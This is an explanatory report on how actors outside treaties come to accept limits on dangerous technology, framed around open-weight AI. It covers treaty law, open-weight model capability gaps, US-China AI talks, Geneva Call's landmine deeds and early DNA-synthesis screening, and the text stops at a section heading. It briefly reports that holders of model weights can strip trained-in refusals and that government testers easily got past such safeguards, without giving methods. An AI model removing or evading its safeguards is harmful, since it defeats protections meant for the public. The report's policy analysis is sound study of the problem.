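# Getting actors outside any treaty to accept limits on dangerous technology

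## Who stands outside a treaty, and why open-weight AI raises the question

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds those that join it. Governments have used treaties to ban chemical weapons and landmines and to slow the spread of nuclear arms. Each has left some actors outside, such as governments that preferred to keep their options open, rebel armies, or territories whose statehood other countries dispute. Some of these outsiders accepted limits anyway, while others were limited because a foreign government or a supplier controlled something they needed. Their history matters for artificial intelligence because anyone can now download some very capable AI models, and no agreement between states covers the people who publish and run them.

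### The consent rule

Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states an old rule that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state, meaning one that has not joined, unless that state consents. Article 35 sets a stricter test for duties. The treaty's members must have intended the provision to create a duty for the third state, and that state must accept the duty expressly and in writing. Neither silence nor following the rule in practice counts as acceptance.

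Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty's rule to bind non-members as customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a rule and regard it as law. The United States, for example, never ratified the Convention but accepts most of it as custom. But custom requires consistent practice, and there is little of it for a technology only a few years old. A state that objects to a customary rule from the start can also usually avoid being bound by it.

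These articles concern states only. A treaty normally binds companies and private persons indirectly, through laws that member governments promise to pass for people under their jurisdiction. A chemist can go to prison for making nerve gas, for example, because governments that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to make it a crime. A government that has not joined has made no such promise, so a chemist there is bound only by whatever laws that government chose to pass for its own reasons.

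So "outsider" covers some very different actors. An armed group, meaning an organised armed force that is not part of a state, cannot sign because treaties of this sort are open only to states. A rebel army that wanted to join the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty would find nowhere to put its name. (A few rules of humanitarian law do apply to every party to a civil war, rebels included. Lawyers accept the result and still argue over how a group comes to owe a duty it never took on.)

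States and territories are another class of outsiders, and it matters whether they choose not to join or are not allowed to. China, Russia and the United States could join the Mine Ban Treaty but have chosen not to. Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention because the United Nations, which keeps the register of members, does not treat it as a state.

Another group is companies that operate under governments outside the treaty. Such a company may be hostile to the rule, indifferent to it or willing to follow it, and its attitude can't be inferred from its government's absence.

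The last group is individuals who hold a copy of the technology. They hardly figure in the history of arms control, since private individuals rarely have missiles, but they are central for anything that can be copied at no cost, such as software or a design file. A person with a copy no longer needs a supplier. That person may even live in a member state whose law forbids the use, but the law is hard to enforce because the police do not know who has the file.

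### What an open-weight model is

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download and run, given the hardware. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from full open source, which would also include the training data and the code. The weights alone aren't enough to rebuild the model from scratch. But they matter most for limiting misuse, because anyone who has them can run the model and can train it further on new material to change what it does, at a small fraction of the original cost.

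With a closed model, by contrast, the user sends a request to the developer's computers and gets an answer back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can monitor use, run classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers), ban a user, repair a weakness, or withdraw the model. All of these measures depend on control over access, so they don't apply to someone who runs an open model on their own machine. A company that hosts an open model for paying customers can add its own checks, but a customer who dislikes them can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

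The safeguards that travel with the file are those the developer trained into the model, chiefly a tendency to decline harmful requests. People who have the weights can remove that too, often easily. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change. When AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models in 2026, the built-in safeguards hardly slowed its testers.

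The developer also cannot take the model back. It can delete the download page and publish a safer version in the hope that people switch, but the copies people already have will keep working, and their owners can pass them along. A treaty concluded next year could govern the next release, but for models already published it would have to regulate users, who are far more numerous than developers and much harder to find.

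Open release also has real benefits. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear, and that some safety research needs the weights. These benefits explain why a developer or its government might refuse a limit.

### Who makes the strongest ones

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names four: Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

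How far open models trail the best closed ones depends on what is measured. AISI takes an open model, finds the closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills. Its figure for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. The new estimate came from a two-part test. The first part used 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a novice with some technical background to work that normally takes ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. The second part used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a many-step attack on its own. On a 32-step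 attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The closed models were well ahead by July, but the lag doesn't show this because it measures only how long the latest catch-up took. In April two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that open models had not yet done so. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026), Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of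 the leading American models on offensive tasks. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so success there overstates what a model could do against a well-guarded company.

AISI warns against applying its hacking estimate to other skills. For capabilities in general, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* relies on outside data and puts the gap between closed and open-weight models at four to eight months. If that is roughly right, a restriction that only closed developers observe works for less than a year before somebody can download a model with a similar ability and no such restriction.

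### What governments have agreed

The United States and China are the two governments whose agreement would matter most here, and they resumed talks on AI in 2026. They had held one earlier round, in May 2024, and agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but no second round followed for two years. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* traces the restart to President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue between governments. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said its purpose was "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, while the official Chinese announcement gave no purpose.

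Bessent's phrase describes the outsider problem almost exactly, but what followed was narrower. China's commerce ministry reported a first session on AI in September, as part of the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). At President Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a channel for contact about AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident, and quotes the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who wrote that dialogue must not drift toward "global governance". In November, shortly before the next meeting, Bessent said that the two sides would also share methods for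 testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments described the outcome differently. Bessent told an American broadcaster that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain always under human control, but its report does not mention a military understanding (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Nine days later, Udinmwen observed that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to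 keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) took a friendlier tone toward open models. It calls its 21 members economies rather than states so that Taiwan can take part alongside China. In the Chengdu Statement of 23 July 2026, ministers of APEC (2026) encouraged members to support open-source models that "employ strong security assurance through development and deployment". They did not define strong security assurance or name anyone to judge it. Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called it the first APEC statement on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

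None of these texts and understandings creates a legal duty. The ministers in Chengdu use the word "encourage", and in places they add that sharing knowledge or practices is voluntary. The dialogue and the incident channel commit two governments to talk. The Shenzhen understanding, if both sides see it as Bessent does, is a political promise about armies. The only treaty in the field is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no rule on publishing weights. China took no part in negotiating it.

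A stronger agreement is conceivable. Hedlin argues that it would be easier to reach if American companies also published leading open-weight models, since both governments would then be giving up something comparable; as things stand, a US proposal could look like a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai has voiced the Chinese side of that worry, warning that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse for treating open-source models as a security matter. If the two governments did sign, their laws could bind developers in both countries, but the agreement would not cover developers in third countries or, for practical purposes, anyone who already had a copy of the models.

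### Three approaches and four questions

People have tried to limit an outsider's conduct in three ways. The first is consent, where the outsider accepts the rule voluntarily, as when an armed group gives up landmines or a company decides to screen its customers. The second is conditional access, where members of an arrangement let the outsider buy, sell or take part only if it follows the same rules they do. Taiwan's chemical industry is the main case. The third is control of supply, which doesn't require the outsider's agreement. A government, or a company between the technology and its users, withholds a good or a service. This works best at a chokepoint, where there are few suppliers and everyone needs what they sell. The cases here range from old American rules on encryption to the current ones on AI chips. The three approaches overlap, since a threat to cut off supply often makes an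 outsider consent.

The same four questions apply to every case: what the outsider gained by accepting the limit, who checked compliance, what losses followed from refusal, and whether those losses fell on those who refused or on somebody else. An actor with no legal duty needs some other reason to accept a limit, such as recognition, a market or being left alone. Inspectors can check a promise about landmines by examining the ground, but they may have nothing to examine when the promise concerns a file on a private disk.

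Whether behaviour changed is the hardest question to answer, because the outsiders most willing to accept a limit tend to be those with the least use for the technology. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence. A better test is whether an outsider gave up something it was using, or would later have used, and whether anyone independent could observe the change.

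## Geneva Call and the armed groups that pledged to give up landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Only states can join, and by the time the treaty came into force in 1999, armed groups were a large part of the problem. Over the next ten years, armed groups used these mines in at least 28 countries, while 21 governments were alleged to have used them. *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) takes these counts from Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the campaign that had pressed for the treaty. Some groups made their own mines, and the heaviest users were probably the FARC guerrillas in Colombia and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka.

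Each treaty member must make the banned acts a crime on its territory, but this does little to deter fighters whom the state already wants to jail or kill. Bongard and Somer, who both worked for Geneva Call, point out that armed groups may also feel no duty to obey rules they never accepted and had no part in writing. Campaigners in the International Campaign to Ban Landmines concluded that mines would not disappear unless these groups gave them up too, and formed a working group on the problem. The working group's leading members started Geneva Call in 2000, according to Geneva Call's *The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A) Commits Itself to the Renunciation* (2001).

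### What a group signs

The new organisation's main tool was the deed of commitment, a written public pledge that follows the treaty's rules. Geneva Call's landmine deed has ten clauses, and a group must accept them all without changes.

Clause 1 of the deed bans any device that explodes "by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This includes home-made bombs with tripwires, factory-made mines, and anti-vehicle mines sensitive enough for a person to set off. It doesn't include explosives that a fighter detonates by remote control, or anti-vehicle mines that only a vehicle can trigger. The group may not use, develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer the banned devices "under any circumstances", and it must destroy those it has. The deed sets no deadline for destroying them, whereas the treaty gives states four years.

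Clause 2 commits the group to help clear mines, destroy stocks, warn civilians and assist victims. Most groups lack the equipment and skill to do much of this themselves, so the clause also allows specialist organisations to come in and bring funding.

Clause 3 of the deed obliges the group to accept monitoring by Geneva Call and its partners, including inspections wherever mines may be present. On paper, this is stricter than the treaty. A state must accept an inspection only if a majority of treaty members vote for it, and it can shield sensitive places and equipment from the inspectors. The group agrees to inspections when it signs and can restrict them only for urgent security reasons.

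Clause 4 of the pledge requires armed groups to issue orders to commanders, provide training, and punish fighters who disobey. Clause 5 describes the pledge as one step towards respecting humanitarian rules in general. Geneva Call has since added deeds on children, sexual violence, health care and starvation.

Under clause 6, the deed does not affect the group's legal status. The wording follows the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which use the same provision so that rebels and governments can accept humanitarian rules without settling the rebels' legal status. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* classifies the deed as a unilateral declaration, so the group consents to its obligations, as treaty law would require of a state, but no government takes on obligations to the group in return.

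The only penalty is in clause 7, which allows Geneva Call to publicise whether the group complies. Under the remaining clauses, the group will encourage others to sign, the deed replaces any weaker statement the group has made, and the deed takes effect when the Canton of Geneva receives it. The deed has no clause on withdrawal.

Leaders usually sign their pledges in the Alabama Room of Geneva's city hall, where governments adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and a cantonal official signs beside them. Movements whose own governments call them criminal gangs rarely get such an occasion. Under Geneva Call's current rules, a group must have a chain of command that can carry orders down to every level, and must give the organisation's staff direct access to the territory it controls.

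### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) fought for decades for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. Its leader, Murad Ebrahim, later said in an interview that the group used anti-personnel mines to defend its camps in the early years, and that some commanders saw no need for a pledge. He himself argued that "if we continued to use landmines, our people suffer". Hickey and Schladt reproduce the interview in a teaching case on the laws of war.

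The Philippine Campaign to Ban Landmines, a local group, made the first contact with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) and did the groundwork, according to ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service. On 27 March 2000 a lawyer for the MILF, Lanang Ali, signed a deed in Geneva. Fighting was getting worse at the time. Over the next two years the Philippine army blamed the MILF for ten mine incidents. The MILF suggested that unexploded army munitions might have caused them and asked for an independent investigation.

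The mission did not take place until April 2002. Throughout 2001 the defence department said it welcomed a mission but considered the area unsafe, and Geneva Call was also short of money. A retired Indian general, Dipankar Banerjee, led the six-member team, which included a French mine specialist. At the last moment the department demanded foreign ministry clearance for the foreign members, which came too late. The technical experts therefore stayed behind, and nobody examined the sites of the ten incidents or the devices the army had recovered. Geneva Call's *New humanitarian mechanism for rebel groups successfully tested in the Philippines* (2002) reports that on 7 April two Filipino members met Murad, then the MILF's military chief, at his field camp in Maguindanao. The next day the full team met an MILF panel near Manila.

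The talks did uncover a violation. The MILF admitted it had protected its camps with home-made explosives that a fighter sets off by pulling a string. It believed these were allowed because they counted as remotely detonated, especially as it placed them in no-man's-land and warned civilians. The mission disagreed, because if fighters retreated and left a device behind, anyone who walked into the string could set it off. The MILF agreed to stop using them, and Murad signed a new, stricter deed at the camp.

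Accusations were few until August 2008, when fighting flared up after a planned agreement on Muslim territory collapsed. Geneva Call collected the government's allegations and put them to the MILF, which answered each one. It denied involvement in some incidents and said it had used permitted weapons in others. Most civilians had fled, so there were few independent witnesses. The MILF quickly accepted a second mission, but the government did not give final clearance until both sides had suspended operations in July 2009.

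The team arrived that November, more than a year after the first incidents. It set out to establish whether anyone had used anti-personnel mines, whether the MILF was responsible, and whether its commanders knew or should have known. It concluded that someone had used mines in two incidents and probably in another. Several armed forces had been active in the area, and the evidence did not show which had laid the mines, although forces associated with the MILF were probably involved in one case. A Philippine official told the interviewers that the military would have liked firmer conclusions. The MILF was disappointed too, because the report did not clear it.

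Afterwards the MILF wrote the ban into an internal order, General Order Number 3, and worked with Geneva Call to explain it to fighters. The 2014 peace agreement commits both the government and the MILF to uphold the deed, as Geneva Call noted at the time. The MILF reaffirmed the deed in 2022.

The MILF did give up a weapon it was using, partly because outsiders came and asked about it. But the evidence that it complied after 2002 is only that few violations were proven, in places where proof was hard to get. The deed also coincided with a peace process, which gave the MILF its own reasons to look reliable.

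### Which signature came first

Accounts differ on which group signed first. Geneva Call's *Progress Report 07* (2007) lists the MILF and a smaller Philippine group first, in March 2000. But its *About us* names the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), the main rebel force in southern Sudan, as the first signatory, in 2001. Other pages date the MILF's deed to 2002.

There were two texts, which explains most of this. The MILF signed an early version on 27 March 2000 and its replacement on 7 April 2002. On 4 October 2001, the SPLM/A signed a deed with the same title as the one Murad later signed. So the MILF and its smaller neighbour were the first to make the pledge, and the SPLM/A was apparently the first to sign it in its present form.

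### How many groups, and how many mines

The landmine deed had 34 signatories in October 2007 and 41 in February 2012. *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, counts 50 by the end of 2014. By January 2019 Geneva Call had approached more than 120 groups, and more than 60 of them had signed at least one of its deeds. In 2025 it dealt with 186 armed groups and trained more than 6,500 of their members, though these figures cover all its subjects, not only landmines. For comparison, a survey by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025) found that 92 groups fully controlled some territory and 138 more were fighting over it.

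The number of signatures overstates the reach of the deed. Sixteen of the first 34 signatories were Somali factions that signed together in November 2002, and several of these soon dissolved. By 2012, 19 of the 41 signatories were no longer active as armed groups, some because they had joined governments and others because they had split up or stopped fighting.

Of the 34 groups in the 2007 report, 16 had used anti-personnel mines or similar devices, or faced allegations of it. Fourteen declared stocks when they signed, and five had reportedly produced mines. So perhaps half were giving up a weapon they had used, and the pledge required little of many of the others.

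The largest known stock belonged to the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara and signed the pledge in 2005. It destroyed its last 2,485 mines in 2019, bringing the total destroyed to 20,493. The process took more than 13 years, and two years after signing, the Polisario had still not told Geneva Call how many mines it held. But a destroyed stockpile is the best evidence of compliance in this record, because outsiders can count the mines and watch them explode, and the group would have to buy or build new ones to use mines in another war.

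### Monitoring and reported violations

Geneva Call monitors signatories in three ways. The groups report on themselves using a standard form. Other organisations in the area, such as demining charities and ceasefire monitors, pass on what they hear. Geneva Call also makes visits. Most are routine, but it carries out a full investigation when an accusation seems serious and nobody else can settle it.

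By early 2012, according to Bongard and Somer, 38 of the 41 signatories had supplied information and Geneva Call had visited 29. Of the 12 it had not visited, seven had dissolved soon after signing, and governments had refused access to the other five. No signatory had ever turned a delegation away. Six had faced formal questions about possible violations, and all replied. Geneva Call had carried out three investigations on the ground, two in the Philippines and one in Somalia. The treaty's members had sent no fact-finding missions to one another, despite credible accusations against several of them.

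In November 2006, United Nations monitors reported that Ethiopia, a treaty member, had supplied 180 anti-personnel mines to Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia that had signed the deed. Puntland denied this and in 2007 opened military stores to Geneva Call, whose inspectors found only 48 such mines, all of which Puntland had declared three years earlier. Specialists destroyed them in 2008. Ethiopia also denied the transfer, but its fellow treaty members did not investigate. Specialists later destroyed another 460 anti-personnel mines in Puntland, which suggests that the 48 were not its whole stock. Inspectors who visit a few camps can confirm what is in them but cannot rule out a cache elsewhere.

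Other accusations ended less clearly. Sudan's government accused the SPLM/A of laying new mines in 2002 and 2003. No one checked the claim independently, and a government representative withdrew it in 2004. In 2007 Turkey made a similar accusation against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had signed the deed a year earlier. The PKK denied it and invited inspectors, but Turkey did not answer Geneva Call's letter, so no inspection took place. Geneva Call concluded from local sources that remote-controlled bombs, which the deed allows, had caused most of the incidents. A few seemed to involve devices that the victim set off, but both sides had laid mines in the past and no one could tell how old these devices were.

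A militia in the Somali town of Jowhar, also a signatory, reportedly laid 38 anti-vehicle mines around an airstrip in 2006, which the exceptions in clause 1 allowed. These exceptions made signing easier because a group could keep much of the military benefit of explosives while honouring the deed. Civilians still gained some protection, since a child can't set off a remote-controlled bomb by stepping on it.

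Bongard and Somer count one case in which Geneva Call found conclusive evidence of a violation, the MILF's strings. When Geneva Call confirms a violation, it first raises it privately with the group's leaders and asks for a remedy. It would publicly repudiate a deed only if a group persisted in serious violations after every other approach had failed, and it says this has never happened. This record may reflect cooperative signatories, Geneva Call's reluctance to use its only penalty against groups whose trust it depends on, or both. The figures come largely from Geneva Call's own staff, so outside evidence would help.

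### Does signing change anything?

The main outside test is a 2018 study by Gleditsch and three other political scientists in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It first uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent will do, to model why anyone would sign.

In the model, a government first decides whether to join the treaty. The armed group it is fighting then decides whether to sign the deed. If only the group has signed, the government gets another chance to join. Finally, whoever has signed decides whether to comply. If the government gives up mines, it loses military strength G, which the group gains. If the group gives them up, it loses A, which the government gains. A government that joins before the group signs earns reputation worth R. It earns nothing by joining afterwards, and loses 2R if it still refuses after the group signs.

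Once the government has joined, the group gets no benefit from signing. It already enjoys whatever restraint the government is going to show. The only reason for a group to sign is therefore to draw the government in, and that requires three things:

- 2R > G, so that the government would rather join than be the one that refused;
- pG > A, where p is the chance that the government would keep its word, so that the group expects to gain more than it gives up;
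- qA > R, where q is the chance that the group would keep its word, because otherwise the government would do better to join first and collect the credit.

If G is 10, A is 7, R is 6, p is 0.8 and q is 0.9, all three conditions narrowly hold, so the government waits, the group signs and the government follows. If q falls to 0.8, the last condition fails, so the government joins first and the group never signs.

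The evidence partly fits the model. Of the 41 groups that had signed by the end of 2009, 36 did so while their government was still outside the treaty. But only three of those 36, two in Iraq and one in Sudan, were in countries whose government had joined by then. Another 17 were in Somalia, which barely had a government to draw into the treaty. The other five of the 41 signed after their government had joined, which should not happen under the model.

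A bigger problem with the model as an account of motives is that it assumes armed groups gain no reputation by signing, on the grounds that nobody expects them to. Yet when the researchers explain why groups keep their promises, they suggest that signing is a rare chance of formal recognition. If so, recognition is also a reason to sign, and some groups would sign whatever their government did.

The statistical part covers countries where Geneva Call was working from 2000 to 2009. Each observation is one government and one armed group it had fought, in one year. The evidence of mine use comes from reports by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research organisation in London. A simple comparison showed no difference in mine use between signatories and other groups, after allowing for the group's size, its control of territory, whether fighting was under way and whether the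 government had joined the treaty. The estimated effect of the deed was 0.042, with a standard error of 0.305.

That comparison could mislead, because groups choose whether to sign. The researchers therefore estimated together whether the government joined, whether the group signed and whether the group used mines, and allowed the unmeasured causes of each to be related. The estimated effect of the deed then became −1.015, with a standard error of 0.466, which is statistically significant. These numbers are on the scale of a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and are not percentages. The estimate implies that signing would lower a group's chance of using mines in a given year from 50% to about 16%. The 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 3% to 46%, so the true effect could be very large or very small.

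The evidence for the treaty's effect was weaker. Its members used mines less in the simple comparison, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for governments that didn't use mines being more likely to join.

After correction, the result for armed groups rests on an inference that signatories were, for reasons missing from the data, more inclined to use mines than comparable groups. This is the opposite of the usual suspicion that only willing parties sign, and it means that an average record counts as restraint. The inference is plausible, since Geneva Call mostly approached groups with a history of mine use. But the best-known signatory, the SPLM/A, fits the usual suspicion better, because it had already stopped using mines when it signed, as Bongard told the researchers.

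There are other reasons for caution. The study has 266 observations of group behaviour, and only 13 of its government–group pairs include a signature. Its measure of mine use includes remote-controlled bombs, which the deed permits, so it would not show a group switching to them from forbidden devices. The method requires factors that affect signing without directly affecting mine use, but one of those it uses is whether the government had laid mines, which could easily prompt a group to lay its own. The results for the treaty also changed between versions of the study. In a 2011 working paper, Gleditsch and colleagues found that, after a similar correction, governments that joined were more likely to continue using mines. The result for the deed was the same in both versions, which makes it more credible.

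The study gives some reason to think the deed restrains groups that sign it, but very little idea of how much. It doesn't fully separate the effect of signing from existing differences between groups that sign and groups that don't, and with so few signatories, perhaps no statistical method could.

### Why groups sign, and why others refuse

The military usefulness of mines explains much of why some groups signed and others refused. When the SPLM/A signed, its representative, Nhial Deng Nhial, told Swissinfo that mines in Sudan had "little practical military value". Gleditsch and colleagues found that groups with more troops were more likely to sign and groups holding territory were less likely to, as one would expect if mines chiefly help a weak force defend ground. Some groups that refused told Geneva Call that they needed mines because their enemy had far more firepower. In 2007 the groups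 refusing included the Colombian guerrillas and several Burmese groups, which were among the heaviest users, and Geneva Call acknowledged that its first signatories had perhaps been the easiest to persuade.

The benefit of the deed itself is recognition. Signing lets a group's leaders show that they can keep an international rule and deal with officials, though it can't make the group lawful. Murad said that a 2001 agreement with the government, which also ruled out such mines, had given the MILF "the image of having respect for international law". That image mattered to the MILF because it hoped to govern. It would matter much less to a group that lives off drug trafficking or rejects international law altogether.

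Signing could also bring practical help. In southern Sudan many donors would pay for mine clearance only where mines were banned, so the SPLM/A's signature released funds. Western Sahara had no international mine clearance when the Polisario signed, and a British charity began work there within months.

An armed group's pledge can also influence the government it is fighting. Nhial said that the SPLM/A's promise did not depend on what Khartoum did, but Swissinfo's *Sudanese rebels sign up to landmine ban* also reports that he hoped it would push Khartoum to ratify the treaty. Sudan ratified two years later. Martin Barber, who had run the United Nations Mine Action Service, said that senior officials would not have felt able to ratify without the SPLM/A's commitment. Sudan is the clearest example of the sequence in the model. In Burundi and Iraq, signatories instead entered government and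 supported the treaty from inside.

Peace talks can produce the same change in behaviour without a deed. Geneva Call failed for years to persuade the FARC to sign, but in 2015 the FARC began removing mines as part of its negotiations with the Colombian government. Another Colombian group, the ELN, refused to sign the deed but cleared 15 kilometres of road it had mined.

Armed groups faced almost no penalty for refusing to sign. A group that refused missed the ceremony and perhaps some aid, but its government was already trying to destroy it, so no one could threaten it with much more. Geneva Call's method therefore works on groups that want something from the outside world. When a group refused, the harm fell on the people living among the mines, who had not been consulted.

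### Legitimacy, access and counter-terrorism law

Turkey has been the most persistent critic. It opposed all contact with the PKK, arguing that engagement gives legitimacy to terrorists and should require the consent of the state concerned. Most treaty members disagreed. Geneva Call replies that under clause 6 the group's legal status does not change, and that talking to a group about mines does not endorse its cause.

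The reply is legally sound but less convincing politically, because recognition is one of the main things a group gets from signing, and fewer groups would sign if the occasion conferred none. A better defence is that the recognition does little harm and civilians get something in return. The Philippine government took roughly that view. It kept its distance from the talks between Geneva Call and the MILF, but it welcomed the result and thought the deed had helped to build confidence.

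Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* raises a more general worry, that a group which gives up one weapon may gain respectability for killing by other means. The worry applies to all the laws of war, and governments gain respectability this way too. It is a reason to give a group that destroys its mines credit only for doing that.

Governments can also defeat the deed by keeping monitors out. India refused visas to Geneva Call's staff, though it let a local partner meet the groups. Colombia discouraged meetings with the FARC and did not let foreign specialists check the road that the ELN said it had cleared. Such obstruction hurts signatories too, because they cannot disprove a false accusation if inspectors are shut out. Some groups that supported the ban told Geneva Call that they would not sign for this reason.

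Counter-terrorism law may be a more serious obstacle, because it can make contact with an armed group a crime. American law forbids giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American charity wanted to teach members of the PKK how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government could prosecute such teaching, reasoning that even peaceful help frees a group's resources for violence and lends it legitimacy. People may still speak in favour of a listed group if they do so independently of it.

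The PKK had signed the landmine deed four years before the ruling. Clause 4 of the deed requires signatories to train their fighters in the ban, and Geneva Call helps them do it. An American who took part in that training would come very close to the conduct that the Court said Congress could punish, which now carries up to 20 years in prison. Geneva Call is Swiss and so less exposed to American law, but the statute also covers certain conduct abroad, and banks and donors tend to avoid anything that might violate it. The Secretary of State can approve exceptions, but an organisation that must ask one government's permission before it speaks to a rebel group will find it harder to persuade the group that it is neutral.

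### More mine use and fewer treaty members

Around 2011, Landmine Monitor confirmed new landmine use by armed groups in only four countries, the fewest since it began counting in 1999. Its *Major Findings* (2025) lists thirteen. Ten are treaty members, including Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the others are India, Myanmar and Pakistan. The number has clearly risen, though part of the recent increase may come from how countries were counted. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, the previous edition gave at least five countries and mentioned the Sahel region of Africa separately.

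Mines and other explosive remnants killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, the highest total since 2020, according to Al-Monitor's *Landmine casualties hit 4 year high states exit ban treaty* (2025). Nearly nine in ten were civilians. Myanmar alone had more than 2,000 casualties, as both the army and its opponents laid more mines. Several Burmese groups have signed the deed, but the largest users of mines there went years without signing it.

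Governments have meanwhile begun to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026 (Arms Control Association, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine tried in July 2025 to suspend its duties under the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The editors of Landmine Monitor said at a press conference in Geneva that the five withdrawals were lawful, because the treaty lets a state leave if it is not at war, but called them a retreat from the norm (transcript in UN Geneva, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025).

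None of the five European states that withdrew from the treaty has a rebellion on its territory, so no armed group that signed the deed has seen its own government leave. But the withdrawals weaken Geneva Call's argument to armed groups. A group that signs the deed accepts in the preamble that the harm done by anti-personnel mines far outweighs their limited military value. The five governments have now decided that mines are worth having against a stronger invader, and groups that refused to sign were making nearly the same argument in 2007. The withdrawals also reduce the reputational pressure on governments that remain outside the treaty, so a group has less hope of drawing its own government in. They also expose a difference in terms, since a state can leave the treaty in peacetime with six months' notice, while a rebel commander who signs the deed agrees to give up mines in the middle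 of a war, with no provision for withdrawing.

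## DNA synthesis companies that screen orders without a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or keep germ weapons, and its Article IV requires each government to prevent such work on its own territory. The treaty is older than the companies that make DNA to order and has no rule about what they may sell. American law restricts who may receive the DNA of certain pathogens, but it doesn't require sellers to check what customers order. Since 2009 the largest sellers have agreed to check orders voluntarily, a form of self-regulation in which they write and police the rules themselves.

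### What the companies sell

A DNA molecule carries information in the order of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. A customer sends a synthesis company a sequence of these letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Biologists use this DNA to develop vaccines and medicines, among many other things. Many orders are for short strands called oligonucleotides, and others are for whole genes. Some laboratories now make their own DNA with benchtop synthesizers bought from manufacturers.

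A piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) warns that a skilled person could use it to reconstruct a virus or make an existing microbe more dangerous. In 2002 three scientists in New York State made poliovirus from made-to-order DNA, without using any live virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company name and had 78 letters of the smallpox genome, out of about 185,000, delivered to a house in London. The reporter had checked with scientists that the fragment posed no danger, but the story showed that many sellers checked their orders only sometimes or not at all.

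Specialists disagree about how much danger unscreened DNA orders add. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe one camp that regards screening as largely for show, because universities already supervise their laboratories, and another that fears a man-made pandemic. Sceptics add that turning DNA into a working pathogen takes practical skill that can't be learned from online instructions, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. The case for screening is that orders reveal both what someone wants and who wants it, as IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* puts it, and that companies can check them before anything ships.

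### The standards war of 2009

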